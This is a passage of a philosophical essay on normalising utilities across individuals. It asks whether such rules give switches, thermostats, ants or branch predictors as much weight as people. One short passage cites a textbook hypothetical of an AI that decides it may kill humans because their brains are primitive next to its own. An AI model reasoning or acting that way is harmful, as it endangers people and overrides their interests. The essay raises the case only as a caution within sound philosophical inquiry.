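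Dhillon and Mertens avoid the problem by assuming that the list already includes each person's best and worst possible outcomes, so D is there from the start and can't be added later. Peitler and Schlag argue that this sort of dependence can be a merit. We learn from D that agent 1 has far worse things to fear than C, just as we learn from the possibility of dying how little the extra toy matters to a child in the kindergarten case. In their terms, D isn't comparable, since no lottery over A, B and C is as bad for agent 1 as D. If D had been worth 0 to both agents, it would have been comparable, and B would still have won.

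They also think it can be reasonable for a choice between two options to depend on what else is available, and they borrow an example from Amartya Sen. A polite guest leaves the last apple in the basket but takes one if there are two. The second apple changes the guest's choice between taking the first one and taking nothing.

Peitler and Schlag's two versions of the range rule handle D differently. If the planner normalises over every outcome possible in the setting, D counts whether or not it is currently available, so adding it to the menu changes nothing. They recommend this version for public policy, where decisions come one after another and ought to be consistent. For bargaining, they recommend normalising over the menu, which in that case includes only options that everyone likes at least as much as having no deal. D would therefore be excluded unless having no deal was just as terrible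 for agent 1. They warn planners against tailoring the context to the case, because planners could then justify almost any choice.

This is a reasonable answer to the objection that irrelevant options affect the result, but it requires the planner to settle a hard factual question. In the policy version, the planner has to know whether D is impossible, in which case B wins, or merely unavailable, in which case C wins.

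*Quantifying Inefficiency* sides with Arrow. It uses its own six axioms, including anonymity, to derive a rule that normalises utilities over the Pareto frontier. D is not on the frontier, so B wins with or without it. But options on the frontier can still change the result. If D were worth 11 to agent 2 instead of 0, it would be agent 2's favourite and would join the frontier. Agent 1's utilities would again span forty points, and C would beat B by about 1.66 to 1.49. The rule also makes an agent's weight depend on other people's preferences, which help determine which options are on the frontier. Brandl's monotonicity condition excludes that, so people who accept anonymity can still disagree about which range to equalise.

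### Two proofs for variance normalisation

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues object to range normalisation for a different reason. They think it gives too much influence to anyone who sorts everything into two categories. In their example about moral theories, Sophie is 99 per cent confident in a form of utilitarianism on which value ranges only from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She is 1 per cent confident in an absolutist theory on which lying is simply wrong. A murderer comes to the door, and she can save her family by lying. If both theories are scaled from 0 to 1, the lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the utilitarian one. Sophie would therefore have to tell the truth, even if her confidence in absolutism were a millionth of one per cent.

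The same thing could happen among people if some find every outcome either perfect or intolerable. Variance normalisation reduces their advantage, and the paper's two proofs are meant to show that it gives everyone an equal say.

One proof uses the distance measure described earlier, which defines an agent's say as the distance from its utilities to the nearest list of equal numbers. Suppose one agent rates two options 3 and 4. The nearest pair of equal numbers is 3.5 and 3.5, at a straight-line distance of about 0.71. If a second agent rates the options 4 and 1, the nearest pair is 2.5 and 2.5, about 2.12 away. The second agent has three times as much say, so dividing its utilities by three gives the two agents equal say.

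With straight-line distance, the nearest flat list repeats the agent's mean, because the shortest path to the line of flat lists meets it at a right angle. The distance is then the square root of the summed squared departures from the mean, which equals the standard deviation times the square root of the number of options. The proof omits this last factor, which is harmless as long as every agent rates the same options. For the measure that leads to MADAM, the nearest flat list repeats the median, and for the one that leads to range normalisation, it repeats the midpoint between best and worst. With two options, all three measures give the second agent three times the say of the first. The measures can disagree only when there are more than two options.

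The proof is sound, but the result depends on how distance is measured. The paper's reason for preferring straight-line distance is geometrical, and it isn't clear why that reason should apply to fairness between people.

The other proof uses an idea from voting theory, which measures a voter's power as the chance of casting the deciding vote when every combination of the others' votes is equally likely. Adding a tiny amount of weight for one agent to a crowd whose preferences are unknown changes the crowd's choice between two options only if the crowd was almost evenly balanced between them. The larger the agent's gap between the options, the less even the balance has to be, so an agent with a gap of 1 is ten times as likely to tip the choice as an agent with a gap of 0.1. Averaged over all pairs of options, an agent's chance of tipping the choice is proportional to its average gap. Giving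 every agent the same chance therefore requires MD.

But an agent cares more about tipping some choices than others. Both its chance of tipping a choice and its gain from doing so are proportional to the gap in utility between the options. Multiplying them gives an expected gain proportional to the squared gap, so a gap of 1 counts for a hundred times as much as a gap of 0.1. The average squared gap between two options drawn at random is twice the variance, so equal expected gains require variance normalisation.

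Both results assume that we know very little. The crowd must be no more likely to favour one option than another, and the presence of one option on a menu must give no information about which others are there. The second assumption seems false of most real choices; for example, anyone who can build a tall domino tower can also build a low one.

Measuring what each agent gains is also circular, because it requires a common unit, which the proof is supposed to provide. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues handle this by requiring that the same normalisation be used both to choose the option and to measure the gains, and they show that only variance normalisation meets this requirement. This makes the rule consistent, but it gives no reason to believe that two agents with equal normalised gains have really gained the same amount.

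Both lines of argument support variance normalisation, while each rival has the support of only one, and the authors count this in its favour. The agreement is a little less impressive than it sounds, because the authors chose to use squared departures in the first proof and squared gaps in the second. Without the squares, each proof would support a rule other than variance normalisation.

The paper's proofs are about moral theories, and it extends them to people by analogy. In one respect the argument is stronger for people, because we can be unfair to a person. The paper considers the objection that nobody can be unfair to a theory, so if a theory implies that little is at stake, we should represent it that way.

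### Behind a veil of ignorance

The veil of ignorance is an older argument for impartiality, and it does not depend on a theorem about normalisation. Suppose you must choose an outcome for a group before learning which member you will become. Harsanyi argued that you should assume you are equally likely to become each member and maximise your expected utility, which means choosing the outcome with the highest average utility. Rawls, who made the term "veil of ignorance" famous, thought that people behind the veil should not rely on such probabilities, and he used the veil to defend his principle of favouring the worst-off.

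If you have an even chance of being Chris or Dorothy, and each one's utilities run from 0 to 1, your expected utility is half the sum calculated earlier, so you choose the low tower.

Tomasik asks why you should have an even chance of becoming either person, when the chance could just as well depend on brain size or power. If it were proportional to brain size, and Dorothy's brain were twice the size of Chris's, you would have a two in three chance of becoming her. You would then choose no tower, just as if we had doubled her utilities. The odds work exactly like the weights in Harsanyi's theorem, so anyone who assumes even odds has already assumed equal weights. Tomasik concludes that the thought experiment lends some support to egalitarian intuitions but does not settle the question.

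A defender could reply that even odds merely express ignorance. If you have no idea who you will be, you have no reason to expect to be Dorothy rather than Chris. That seems right for two people, but it relies on a list of candidates that includes each of them once. If the list also included every thermostat, even odds would make you almost certain to become a thermostat.

Even odds don't determine the unit of utility either, since multiplying Dorothy's utilities by ten would again change the choice to no tower. To choose sensibly, you would have to know how bad it is to be Dorothy beside a tall tower compared with being Chris without one. Harsanyi could appeal to this knowledge because he believed in interpersonal comparisons. For someone who shares that belief, the veil is a good argument for counting equal gains equally. But range normalisation also needs the distance from worst to best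 to be an equal gain for everyone, and the veil doesn't show that.

### Exaggerated reports

Equal weights have a practical advantage when people report their own utilities, because nobody can gain influence by scaling up all their numbers. In the example with options A, B and C, adding the raw utilities gives B 11 points and A and C 10 each. Agent 2 could make its favourite, C, win by claiming to care ten times as much about everything, which would raise C to 100 and B only to 74. Under range normalisation this claim has no effect. Tomasik quotes the game theorist Ken Binmore making the same point about bargaining, that changing the scale of your utilities doesn't change your power, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't warm a room.

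The protection covers only exaggerations that stretch the whole scale. With D on the list, C wins by 1.75 to 1.55, although agent 1 would prefer B. If agent 1 claims that C is worth −10 instead of 0, C's total falls to 1.5 and B wins. Agent 1 can also make B win by understating how bad D is, so a rule meant to protect people equally can reward them for hiding what they fear most. If agent 1 says that D is no worse than C, its utilities appear to span only ten points, and each point counts four times as much.

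Agent 2 can exaggerate too, for instance by claiming that B is worthless. If everyone rates every option at the top or bottom of the scale, the numbers no longer show how strongly anyone prefers anything, which was the reason for using utilities instead of rankings. Misreporting is a problem for other rules too. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any rule with at least three possible winners and no element of chance either gives someone a motive to misreport in some situation or lets one person always choose the winner.

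Choosing partly by chance can remove any incentive to lie about preferences, but the result may fall far short of the highest possible sum of utilities. *Quantifying Inefficiency* studies how to assign objects to people without using money. In random serial dictatorship, people take turns in a random order, and each takes their favourite among the objects left. Nobody can gain by lying about their preferences. The average loss compared with the best possible assignment is at most about 0.69, when each person's utilities are scaled to run from 0 to 1 over the Pareto frontier. But any method that uses only rankings can lose nearly 0.5 in large groups.

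A planner who distrusts people's reports can look at what they buy. Economists usually add up consumer surplus, which is how much more buyers would have been willing to pay than they did. Tomasik objects that measures based on willingness to pay give the most weight to the wealthiest. Peitler and Schlag show how the range rule would change such a calculation.

In one example, a company sells a product to equal numbers of students and adults. It would charge students $20 and adults $35 if it could set separate prices, and everyone $30 if it could not. A single price raises the adults' surplus from $61,250 to $80,000 and cuts the students' from $10,000 to $2,500. Total surplus rises, so the usual measure favours a single price. The range rule divides each group's surplus by the surplus it would get if the product were sold at cost (here, $0). Under a single price, the students' score falls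 from 0.25 to about 0.06, while the adults' rises only from 0.25 to about 0.33, so the rule favours separate prices.

That looks like an improvement if students pay less because they have less money. But if they don't care much about the product, the rule has given a weak preference too much weight. The planner can't tell which is true from sales figures alone.

### Were the axioms meant for very different minds?

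The individuals in this literature are mostly people or things that belong to people. Peitler and Schlag write about children, consumers, bargainers and one person's successive selves, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write about the moral theories someone is undecided between. The exception is Tomasik, who asks how to compare brains of different sizes and types but offers no axioms.

Peitler and Schlag explain anonymity as the demand that a planner attend to people's preferences and not to their identities. Among people, this is an attractive ban on favouritism, because it stops the planner from counting Ann for more just because she is Ann. But the formal condition treats every difference other than preferences as part of identity, including whether an individual has a nervous system. If one of the individuals is a thermostat, the group's ranking must stay the same when Ann and the thermostat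 exchange preferences, and the planner must ignore everything else that distinguishes them. Someone could readily accept anonymity for people and have no view about this case.

The appeal to fairness weakens in a similar way, because it is far from obvious that we can wrong a thermostat by ignoring it, as we can wrong Dorothy. The third reading treats equal weights as a way for people to agree on a common scale. A thermostat can't take part in an agreement, so this reading doesn't obviously extend to it either.

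Without anonymity, Brandl's remaining conditions still require the planner to add up utilities that run from 0 to 1, but they allow each agent its own positive weight. A planner could give Dorothy a million times the thermostat's weight without violating any of them.

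## Why does a very simple system get as much weight as a person?

If the planner accepts anonymity, it can no longer give Dorothy a million times the thermostat's weight. The consequences are easy to calculate with an even simpler system, such as an imaginary light switch whose only preference is to be on. We'll leave aside for now whether a real switch could prefer anything, and score "on" as 1 and "off" as 0.

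A man might care only that the lamp wired to this switch stays dark. He remembers his childhood, worries about tomorrow and can explain why he hates the light. His utilities are also 1 and 0, in the opposite order. A normalisation rule subtracts a baseline and divides by a spread, both calculated from the agent's utilities. Some rules also need a list of outcomes and their probabilities, but these are the same for everyone. No term in the formulas represents memory, self-awareness or feeling. If "on" and "off" are equally likely, the man and the switch get equal weights, and the two outcomes tie.

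Few people are like that man. Most of us care about many things, and the comparison with the switch then takes some arithmetic.

### A hundred concerns against one

Suppose Ann has 100 concerns, including her health, her brother's marriage and the survival of the local library. They all matter equally to her, and each independently has a 50% chance of going well. Her utility is the number that go well, from 0 to 100. The switch has a 50% chance of being on.

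Range normalisation divides Ann's utilities by 100, the difference between her best and worst outcomes, so each of her concerns is worth 0.01. The switch's utilities already run from 0 to 1, so its one concern is worth 1.

For variance normalisation we need Ann's standard deviation. Each concern contributes either 0 or 1, both 0.5 away from the mean, so its variance is 0.25. The variances of independent quantities add, so Ann's variance is 25 and her standard deviation is 5. Dividing by 5 makes each concern worth 0.2 and her whole scale, from worst to best, 20 points long. The switch has a standard deviation of 0.5, so its single concern is worth 2, which is also the length of its scale.

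| | Ann | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| One concern, range normalisation | 0.01 | 1 |
| Worst to best, range normalisation | 1 | 1 |
| One concern, variance normalisation | 0.2 | 2 |
| Worst to best, variance normalisation | 20 | 2 |

On any single issue, the switch outweighs Ann by a hundred to one under range normalisation and by ten to one under variance normalisation. To turn the switch on, a planner would let ninety-nine of her concerns go badly under the range rule, or nine under the variance rule. The other rules described earlier also favour the switch, by a hundred to one under max-mean and mean-min, about eleven to one under MD and about eight to one under MADAM.

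The problem gets worse as a person has more concerns. With *n* concerns, each is worth 1/*n* under range normalisation and 2/√*n* under variance normalisation, so each of 10,000 concerns would be worth 0.0001 or 0.02, respectively. Under variance normalisation, though, the person's whole scale would grow to 200 points.

Whether Ann and the switch have the same weight depends on how weight is measured. Range normalisation makes their scales equally long, but Ann almost never gets near either end of hers. The chance that all 100 of her concerns go well is less than one in 10³⁰, and about 96 per cent of the time between 40 and 60 of them do. Her standard deviation on the normalised scale is only 0.05, against 0.5 for the switch, so by that measure the switch has ten times her say. Variance normalisation makes their standard deviations equal, but it makes her scale ten times as long as the switch's.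 One critic could complain that the variance rule gives Ann a tenth of the switch's weight, and another that it gives her ten times as much, and both figures would be correct.

I think the figure for a single concern is more informative in practice, because a planner can rarely settle everything a person cares about at once. Most decisions are about one thing, such as a library or a clinic.

The rules give a single issue less weight when a system cares about many other things to a comparable degree. Psychologically complex beings usually do, but the rules do not penalise complex minds as such. Suppose one of Ann's concerns, surviving the year, matters to her a hundred times as much as each of the other ninety-nine. Her survival is then worth 0.5 under range normalisation and 1.99 under variance normalisation, almost exactly what the variance rule gives the switch. A control panel with a hundred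 unrelated settings would fare as badly as Ann did originally, because it has the same preference structure.

Ann's 20-point scale also requires her concerns to be independent, but a serious illness could damage her work, marriage and savings together. If all 100 concerns always went well or badly together, her standard deviation would be 50, each concern would be worth 0.02 under the variance rule, and her scale would shrink to 2 points, the same as the switch's. Even a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of concerns would cut the value of each from 0.2 to about 0.06. Her longer scale under variance normalisation therefore depends on how far her concerns go well or badly together, which seems an odd basis for her weight.

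Tomasik's essay on brain size, on the website Reducing Suffering, includes a thought experiment by Robert Wiblin that makes the penalty look stranger. It compares a mouse with a Mouse+, which has the same brain plus a lot of extra machinery that lets it do more. Wiblin suggests that the extra features should perhaps count for more than nothing. Suppose the mouse cares only about avoiding an electric shock, and the machinery gives Mouse+ ninety-nine further concerns like Ann's. Avoiding the shock then counts for a tenth as much for Mouse+ as for the mouse under the variance rule, and a hundredth as much under the range rule, although the part of the brain that registers the shock is the same in both.

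The same thing happens between people. Peitler and Schlag apply their menu-based rule to one person dividing a stock of goods over her lifetime, and treat her self in each period as a separate individual. They assume that each self cares about the present and the future but not the past, so the first self has a concern for every period and the last has only one. Suppose there are two periods, no discounting, and utility equal to the square root of consumption. The later self does best when all the goods are saved for the second period, which is worth 1 to it. The earlier self does best with an equal split, which is worth √2 to it, so after normalisation each of its two concerns gets only 0.71 times the weight of the later self's one concern. In total, the second period gets a weight of 1.71 and the first 0.71, and the rule saves about 85 per cent of the goods for later. It would save 80 per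 cent even without normalisation, because both selves care about the second period. Normalisation adds the rest because the later self has fewer concerns.

### A preference for something rare

If the probability that the switch is on were 0.01 instead of 0.5, its range would still be 1, so range normalisation would treat it as before. But its variance would be 0.01 × 0.99, which makes its standard deviation just under 0.1. Under variance normalisation, its concern would therefore be worth about 10 instead of 2, and turning it on would count for as much as fifty of Ann's concerns.

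If the switch has probability *p* of being on, its stake is 1 divided by the square root of *p*(1 − *p*). The stake is smallest, at 2, when *p* is a half, and it grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. If *p* is below about one in 400, the stake exceeds 20 points, and the planner should turn the switch on even if doing so makes every one of Ann's concerns go from well to badly.

This weakens one argument Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give for variance normalisation, that it restrains agents that sort everything into two categories, as a switch does. It restrains the switch when "on" and "off" are both common, but increases the switch's influence when one of them is rare. The two other rules they introduce, MD and MADAM, do worse here. At a probability of 0.01, the switch's concern is worth about 50 points under MD, where Ann's entire scale is about 18 points long, and 100 under MADAM, where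 her scale is about 25.

A defender can say that the large weight is fair, because the switch's preference makes a difference so seldom that it needs a large weight on those occasions to have as much influence overall as a person's. This fits the voting-power argument, where equal say means equal expected gains over many randomly drawn choices. However, it assumes that the planner will rarely be able to turn the switch on. If the planner could do so on any day and never has, "on" is rare only because of the planner's own habits, and a planner who took probabilities from experience would give the switch more weight the longer the planner left it off. Taking the probabilities from a prior, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose, prevents this, but somebody then has to decide how likely a switch is to be on before seeing any evidence about switches.

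### Wishes that nobody will grant

Ann's library counts for little because she has ninety-nine other concerns, even when the library is the only thing under discussion. People who accept this result for a switch may still find it unfair among human beings.

Suppose two sisters, Mia and Rosa, are to share a stock of food. Each one's utility is the square root of the fraction she receives, so the first mouthfuls matter most. If they have equal weights, the planner gives them half each. Rosa would also love a telescope, which would raise her utility by 1, as much as going from no food to all of it. The planner decides that telescopes are too expensive, so nobody gets one. But if the range rule covers every possible outcome, Rosa's scale now runs from 0 to 2, so her utility from food counts for half as much as Mia's. The planner then gets the highest weighted total by giving Mia 80 per cent of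 the food and Rosa 20. Rosa loses more than half her food because she wanted a telescope she didn't get.

Normalising over the menu would restore the equal split, because no option on it includes a telescope. It would also bring back the kindergarten problem, which Peitler and Schlag solve by adding outcomes in which each of the other children dies.

Rosa's telescope has the same formal effect as those deaths. The planner won't bring it about, but including it stretches her scale and makes what is actually at stake look small. Yet the stretching seems right for the children and wrong for Rosa, probably because we already think death is about equally bad for every child but doubt that Rosa's hunger is only half as bad as Mia's. Both reactions are interpersonal comparisons, which the rule was supposed to avoid.

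It is hard to keep options that nobody will choose from having some influence. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* reports that a non-dictatorial normalisation that leads to Pareto outcomes can't be independent of irrelevant alternatives. The menu-based rule ignores every option off the menu, but adding a third option to the menu can change how it ranks the other two. A planner who prefers to count absent options can give unlikely ones less weight, as variance normalisation does. Suppose every division of the food is equally likely beforehand, and the telescope's arrival is independent of the division. Rosa gets about 15 per cent of the food if the telescope has an even chance of arriving, about 46 per cent if it has a 1-in-100 chance, and half if it has no chance.

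That is a considerable improvement, provided the probabilities don't come from the planner's own plans. A planner who knew what it was going to do would assign that outcome a probability of 1. Everyone's variance would then be zero, and the method would have to divide by zero. A planner who uses a prior instead has to include the telescope at the probability it had before anyone looked at the price.

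It is also unclear how many preferences a person has. Tomasik distinguishes active preferences, which someone is feeling now, from passive ones, which are latent in the brain. You presumably prefer not to hang upside down from an elephant's trunk, though you may never have thought about it, and he notes that people seem to have infinitely many such preferences. Perhaps most of them reduce to a few basic ones, such as not being injured or frightened, in which case the one about the elephant adds nothing new to your scale. But if each is a separate concern of equal importance, every new one reduces the weight of the others, and with infinitely many there is no best outcome to score as 1. Daniel Hausman accepted a similar limit in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995). His case for range normalisation holds only if preferences are bounded, since otherwise the distances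 above and below any option are infinite for everybody.

Counting only active preferences would avoid most of this, but it would also make Ann's weight on the library vary with what else she was thinking about that morning.

### When everything is at stake

A defender of equal say could accept all the arithmetic and still argue that the switch deserves its weight, because being on is its only preference, while the library is just a hundredth of what Ann cares about.

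The essay on Reducing Suffering develops this defence for small animals. It treats a mind of any size as a unified agent with its own utility function, and measures how well that agent is doing against the best and worst it can experience. Stubbing a toe may set off more neural activity in a person than a fatal shock does in a fruit fly, but the stubbed toe is trivial to the person, while the shock may be the most overwhelming thing the fly ever experiences.

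Tomasik illustrates the point with Harry the Human and Sam the Snail. Harry is doing jumping jacks to music when his knee sends 500 pain signals, about as many as the pleasant signals from the music and the exercise. He considers stopping, but the pain falls to 50 signals and he carries on. Sam is moving towards something attractive, with 5 pleasant signals, when an experimenter gives him a shock that produces 50 pain signals, and he recoils at once. Harry would hardly mention a pain of 50 signals, but for Sam it might be among the worst he can remember.

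Refusing to judge a small creature's loss by the standards of a large one has some merit. The essay cites Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, which imagines a machine that has learned that humans think it acceptable to kill insects because insect brains are primitive. Human brains are primitive compared with the machine's, so it concludes that it may kill humans. Anyone who dismisses the switch because Ann has so many more concerns would need an answer for a being with a million times as many concerns as Ann.

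An agent can have everything at stake and still have very little at stake. "Everything" means the whole of the agent's own scale, and normalisation leaves out how long that scale is. A child who drops her only coin down a drain has lost all her money, but her father, who has lost a tenth of his savings, has lost far more. We can compare their losses because both are in the same currency. The defender will reply that Ann and the switch share no common unit, so nobody can say that the switch's "everything" is smaller. That is a fair reply to anyone who works from preferences alone, but without a common unit nobody can say that the two are the same size either. To conclude that all that matters to the switch should count as much as all that matters to Ann, the defender must either claim that they are the same size or appeal to a separate principle of fairness.

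Carl Shulman's response to the story of Harry and Sam suggests how the size of a scale could change while the preferences stay the same. Suppose someone turned down all of Harry's pleasures and pains by a factor of ten. He could still choose between foods and places much as before, losing only the finest gradations, but he would remember his earlier experiences as stronger and richer. Tomasik answers that Sam would report the same drop if someone turned his signals down, so each is only comparing himself with his own starting point. That seems correct, so we can't use the case to tell whose scale is longer. It does show that Harry's worst outcome could remain his worst, with everything still at stake, after most of what made it bad had gone.

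The defence is also hard to maintain for the simplest systems. The essay credits Daniel Dewey with observing that a system with only two states, pain and no pain, would suffer "cosmic amounts of pain" if an experience were more intense the larger the share of a mind's possible states it took up. Tomasik's real-world candidate is a branch predictor, a circuit that guesses which way a program will go next so that the processor can start work early. If its goal is to guess correctly, each wrong guess is the worst thing that can happen to it. He finds this morally trivial compared with predators tearing apart a conscious zebra.

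Most people would agree with him. Hausman offers the preference theorist a way to resist, because he sees little reason to think that our everyday comparisons of welfare are comparisons of preference satisfaction. If Hausman is right, the zebra's fate can be worse even though the predictor's preference is just as thoroughly frustrated. The range rule can then still measure how frustrated preferences are, but it is much harder to believe that a planner who wants to promote welfare should add up those measurements.

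The predictor's weight also depends on how we describe its goal, even though the circuit and its guesses stay the same. In a footnote, Tomasik considers a version whose goal is to minimise the delay that its guesses cause. Its worst outcome is then an endless delay, perhaps because the computer fails before it can fetch the right instructions, and an ordinary wrong guess moves it only a tiny fraction of the way down its scale.

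## Which systems count as agents, and what follows from their numbers?

The light switch got as much weight as a man because we assumed it preferred to be on. A planner dealing with real switches has to decide whether they prefer anything. That decision determines their weight under an equal-say rule, which gives full weight to any system that counts as an agent and none to any other.

### From gravity to nations

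Tomasik collects cases that make it hard to say where preferences begin. We may thwart a thermostat when we open a window in winter. A computer may prefer to finish its calculations, in which case we thwart it by unplugging it. Gravity brings a thrown ball back down, and a knee jerks when a hammer taps it. Among more complex systems, companies and nation states pursue goals strategically, and economists often use the same type of equation for a consumer's utility as for a firm's output.

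If behaviour is the only test, all of these qualify, and so does nearly everything else. niplav (2023) points out that any system at rest would then seem to have what it wants, so a ball on the floor would be a satisfied agent. We could also read whatever a person does as what she most prefers, which would leave a planner with no unfulfilled human preferences to consider. A behavioural test can also miss agents, such as a completely paralysed person, who does less than a thermostat. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) observes that outside conditions may prevent a system from doing what it otherwise could.

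Tomasik thinks that either consciousness or agency might qualify a system for moral consideration, and he mentions minimum complexity as another option. A consciousness test includes the paralysed person and excludes gravity and the knee. It probably excludes companies, although the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. The test is less helpful for insects, because nobody knows how far down the animal kingdom consciousness goes.

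*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a system that has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to reach that goal. The paper argues that applying any of these conditions requires a choice that the facts don't settle. For example, a thermostat adapts in the sense that it responds when the room cools, but by another standard it never adapts, because it always responds to the same temperature in the same way. It is also unclear what counts as having a goal, since even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill.

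One way to decide which systems count as agents, which goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is to treat a system as having goals when that helps us understand it. This may be good scientific practice, but it is an odd test of moral weight. A child may find it useful to think about what a thermostat wants, while a heating engineer has no need to, and it would be strange if the thermostat's moral weight depended on which of them was considering it.

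A stricter test would require a system to evaluate alternatives before acting. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy* denies on roughly this ground that a thermostat is a true agent, because it merely reacts. The test also excludes gravity and the knee-jerk reflex. But a chess program would pass, since it evaluates huge numbers of alternatives, and a newborn baby might fail.

Complexity alone doesn't work as a test, since a hurricane is complex and presumably wants nothing. It makes more sense as an extra condition for systems that already seem to have goals. Tomasik notes that a digital thermostat, with its small computer, display and buttons, is much more complex than a bond between two atoms. So a planner could set the threshold between them, but could equally well set it above the thermostat or above the ant.

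### One agent or many?

A system that passes the test might contain others that also pass. If a company and its employees all count, then the planner counts some of the employees' concerns twice. Tomasik is inclined not to care about companies or governments apart from the people in them, though he isn't sure he would still hold this view after further thought. He also doubts that a nation is unified enough to be an agent. If you ask the United States a question, a particular person will write the reply, and it is hard to see why we should attribute it to the whole country.

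Brains raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Tomasik compares a decision to an election among parts of the brain, in which some parts vote to go to sleep and others to stay awake and answer a comment on the internet. A 55 to 45 vote for staying awake is a weak preference, whereas the vote to pull your hand out of scalding water is a landslide. He thinks it makes little difference whether we count the votes separately or only the net result, since both give a margin of 10.

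That is right if all the votes are already in the same unit, but it fails once we normalise. Suppose a person's only options are sleeping and staying awake, and the 100 parts of her brain vote 55 to 45 for staying awake. If we treat her as one agent, range normalisation makes her preference worth one point, however close the vote was. If we treat each part as an agent with its own scale from 0 to 1, staying awake wins by ten points. This gives her ten times the influence of a neighbour counted as one agent, although nothing about her has changed.

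Counting the parts could also lead a planner to overrule the person. Tomasik imagines someone who wouldn't accept a kick in the knee in exchange for a day at an amusement park, although most of her neurons would. His intuition is that we shouldn't kick her, but he feels some sympathy for the neurons that miss out on the rides.

### Preferences in a grid of cells

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, tries to avoid drawing a line between agents and everything else. He thinks concepts like life, personhood and sentience are very hard to define for physical systems in yes-or-no terms, so his method includes every physical object and uses probability to work out how far each one has a preference.

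His model world is a cellular automaton, a collection of cells that are each in one of a few possible states, with a fixed rule that determines the collection's next state from its present one. A history is the full sequence of these states. A structure is a pattern on any finite set of cells, so it might be a thermostat, half a thermostat or a patch of empty space. The model doesn't specify which structures are agents, so the task is to identify them.

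To find out whether a structure *s* has a goal, Oesterheld imagines that somebody chose *s* in order to maximise some utility function *u*, which assigns a number to every possible history. He then uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, to ask how likely it is that *u* was the chooser's goal:

P(*u* | *s*) = P(*s* | *u*) × P(*u*) / P(*s*)

P(*s* | *u*) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser with goal *u* would pick *s*, so it is high if *s* serves *u* unusually well. Almost any solid lump would fall as the ball does, so the ball's fall is very weak evidence that anyone chose it to fall. P(*u*) is the plausibility of the goal before we look at the structure, and Oesterheld suggests making it higher for goals that are simpler to describe. Otherwise we could credit any object with a contrived goal that fits it perfectly. P(*s*) makes the probabilities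 of all the goals add up to 1.

For example, suppose 1,000 different structures could fit in a certain space, and there are only two possible goals: a warm room, with a prior probability of 1 per cent, and "don't care", with 99 per cent. A chooser who doesn't care picks each structure with probability 0.001, while one who wants warmth picks the thermostat with probability 0.1 and a stone with probability 0.0001. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of having the goal of a warm room is about 50 per cent for the thermostat and about 0.1 per cent for the stone.

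The structure's welfare in a history *h* is the sum of P(*u* | *s*) × *u*(*h*) over all possible utility functions. If a warm room scores 1 and a cold one 0, warming the room raises the thermostat's welfare by 0.5 and the stone's by 0.001. "Don't care" gives every history the same score, so it never affects a choice. The last step is to add up the welfare of every structure at every moment of the history.

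Oesterheld acknowledges that the formula doesn't solve the problem of interpersonal comparison, because the unit of each utility function is still arbitrary. In a footnote, he suggests that a scale from 0 to 1 would be especially suitable. Since a structure's probabilities add up to 1 and no utility on that scale exceeds 1, a single structure can never have more than one point at stake. Even if we were certain of everything a person wanted, her stake could be at most twice the thermostat's in the example. The preference for simple goals doesn't help her either, because most human aims take a long time to describe. Oesterheld considers letting one structure have several utility functions at once and another have none, which would remove this limit, but he doesn't adopt the idea.

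However, the formula applies to structures, and a person contains many of them. Ann without one of her hairs is also a pattern on a set of cells, and it is about as good evidence of Ann's goals as the whole of Ann. Ten such dispensable parts give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, overlapping structures with nearly the same goals. Ann has far more dispensable parts than a thermostat, so the sum might give her enormously more weight. It also gives more weight to things that last longer, because it counts each structure again at every moment. Tomasik similarly proposes counting the moments for which an agent holds a preference, though he notices that this could make helping the old more important than helping the young.

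Oesterheld concedes that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total. This is hard to check because nobody can compute the sum, even for a simple cellular automaton. He also admits that the sum may depend on the order of its terms or grow without limit. In principle, a planner could use his definition to look for preferences without a list of agents, but these problems leave it unclear how much weight simple agents would get.

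### Twenty quadrillion ants

We can at least count ordinary animals. *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (Schultheiss, Nooten and colleagues, 2022) combines 489 studies from every continent and estimates that there are about 20 quadrillion ants (20 × 10¹⁵). There are about 8 billion people. If each ant counts as much as each person, ants together count about 2.5 million times as much as humanity.

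Suppose a policy moved every person alive from their worst outcome to their best. After range normalisation, this would be worth 8 billion points. If the policy also moved each of the estimated 20 quadrillion ants down its own scale by one part in 2.5 million, the losses would cancel the gains. The uncertainty in the ant estimate makes no practical difference. The margin of error alone, 5 quadrillion ants, is 625,000 times the number of people.

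The total depends much more on what we count as an agent. An ant colony acts in a coordinated way, so we could count the colony as the agent instead of the ant. If colonies had 10,000 members on average, there would be two trillion of them, and they would outnumber people by only 250 to one.

Smaller animals are even more numerous. According to Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, the soil contains around 10¹⁹ arthropods, about 95 per cent of them mites and springtails. That is 500 for every ant and more than a billion for every person. Tomasik suspects that plants and bacteria might dominate the calculation unless it is adjusted for what a brain can do.

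Small animals can together outweigh people even if each counts for much less than a person. In *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, Sebo (2023) assumes hedonist utilitarianism and supposes that an insect can probably feel less pleasure and pain than a human. His title plays on Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion". Parfit begins with a choice between a million people with a million units of pleasure each and two million people with 999,999 each. Many people would choose the second population. But if we keep doubling the population and taking one unit from each person, we end up with a vast number of people who have one unit each and far more pleasure in total than the first million had. In Sebo's version, the large population consists of ants. If they would have more pleasure in total than a smaller human population, utilitarians should choose the ants, other things being equal.

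Sebo thinks utilitarians should accept this conclusion in theory. They could escape it by giving up hedonism, by denying that more total pleasure is always better, or by denying that we must always do what is best, but he considers each option worse than accepting it. He also thinks our discomfort is weak evidence against the conclusion, because self-interest and prejudice against other species would make us uncomfortable even if it were true.

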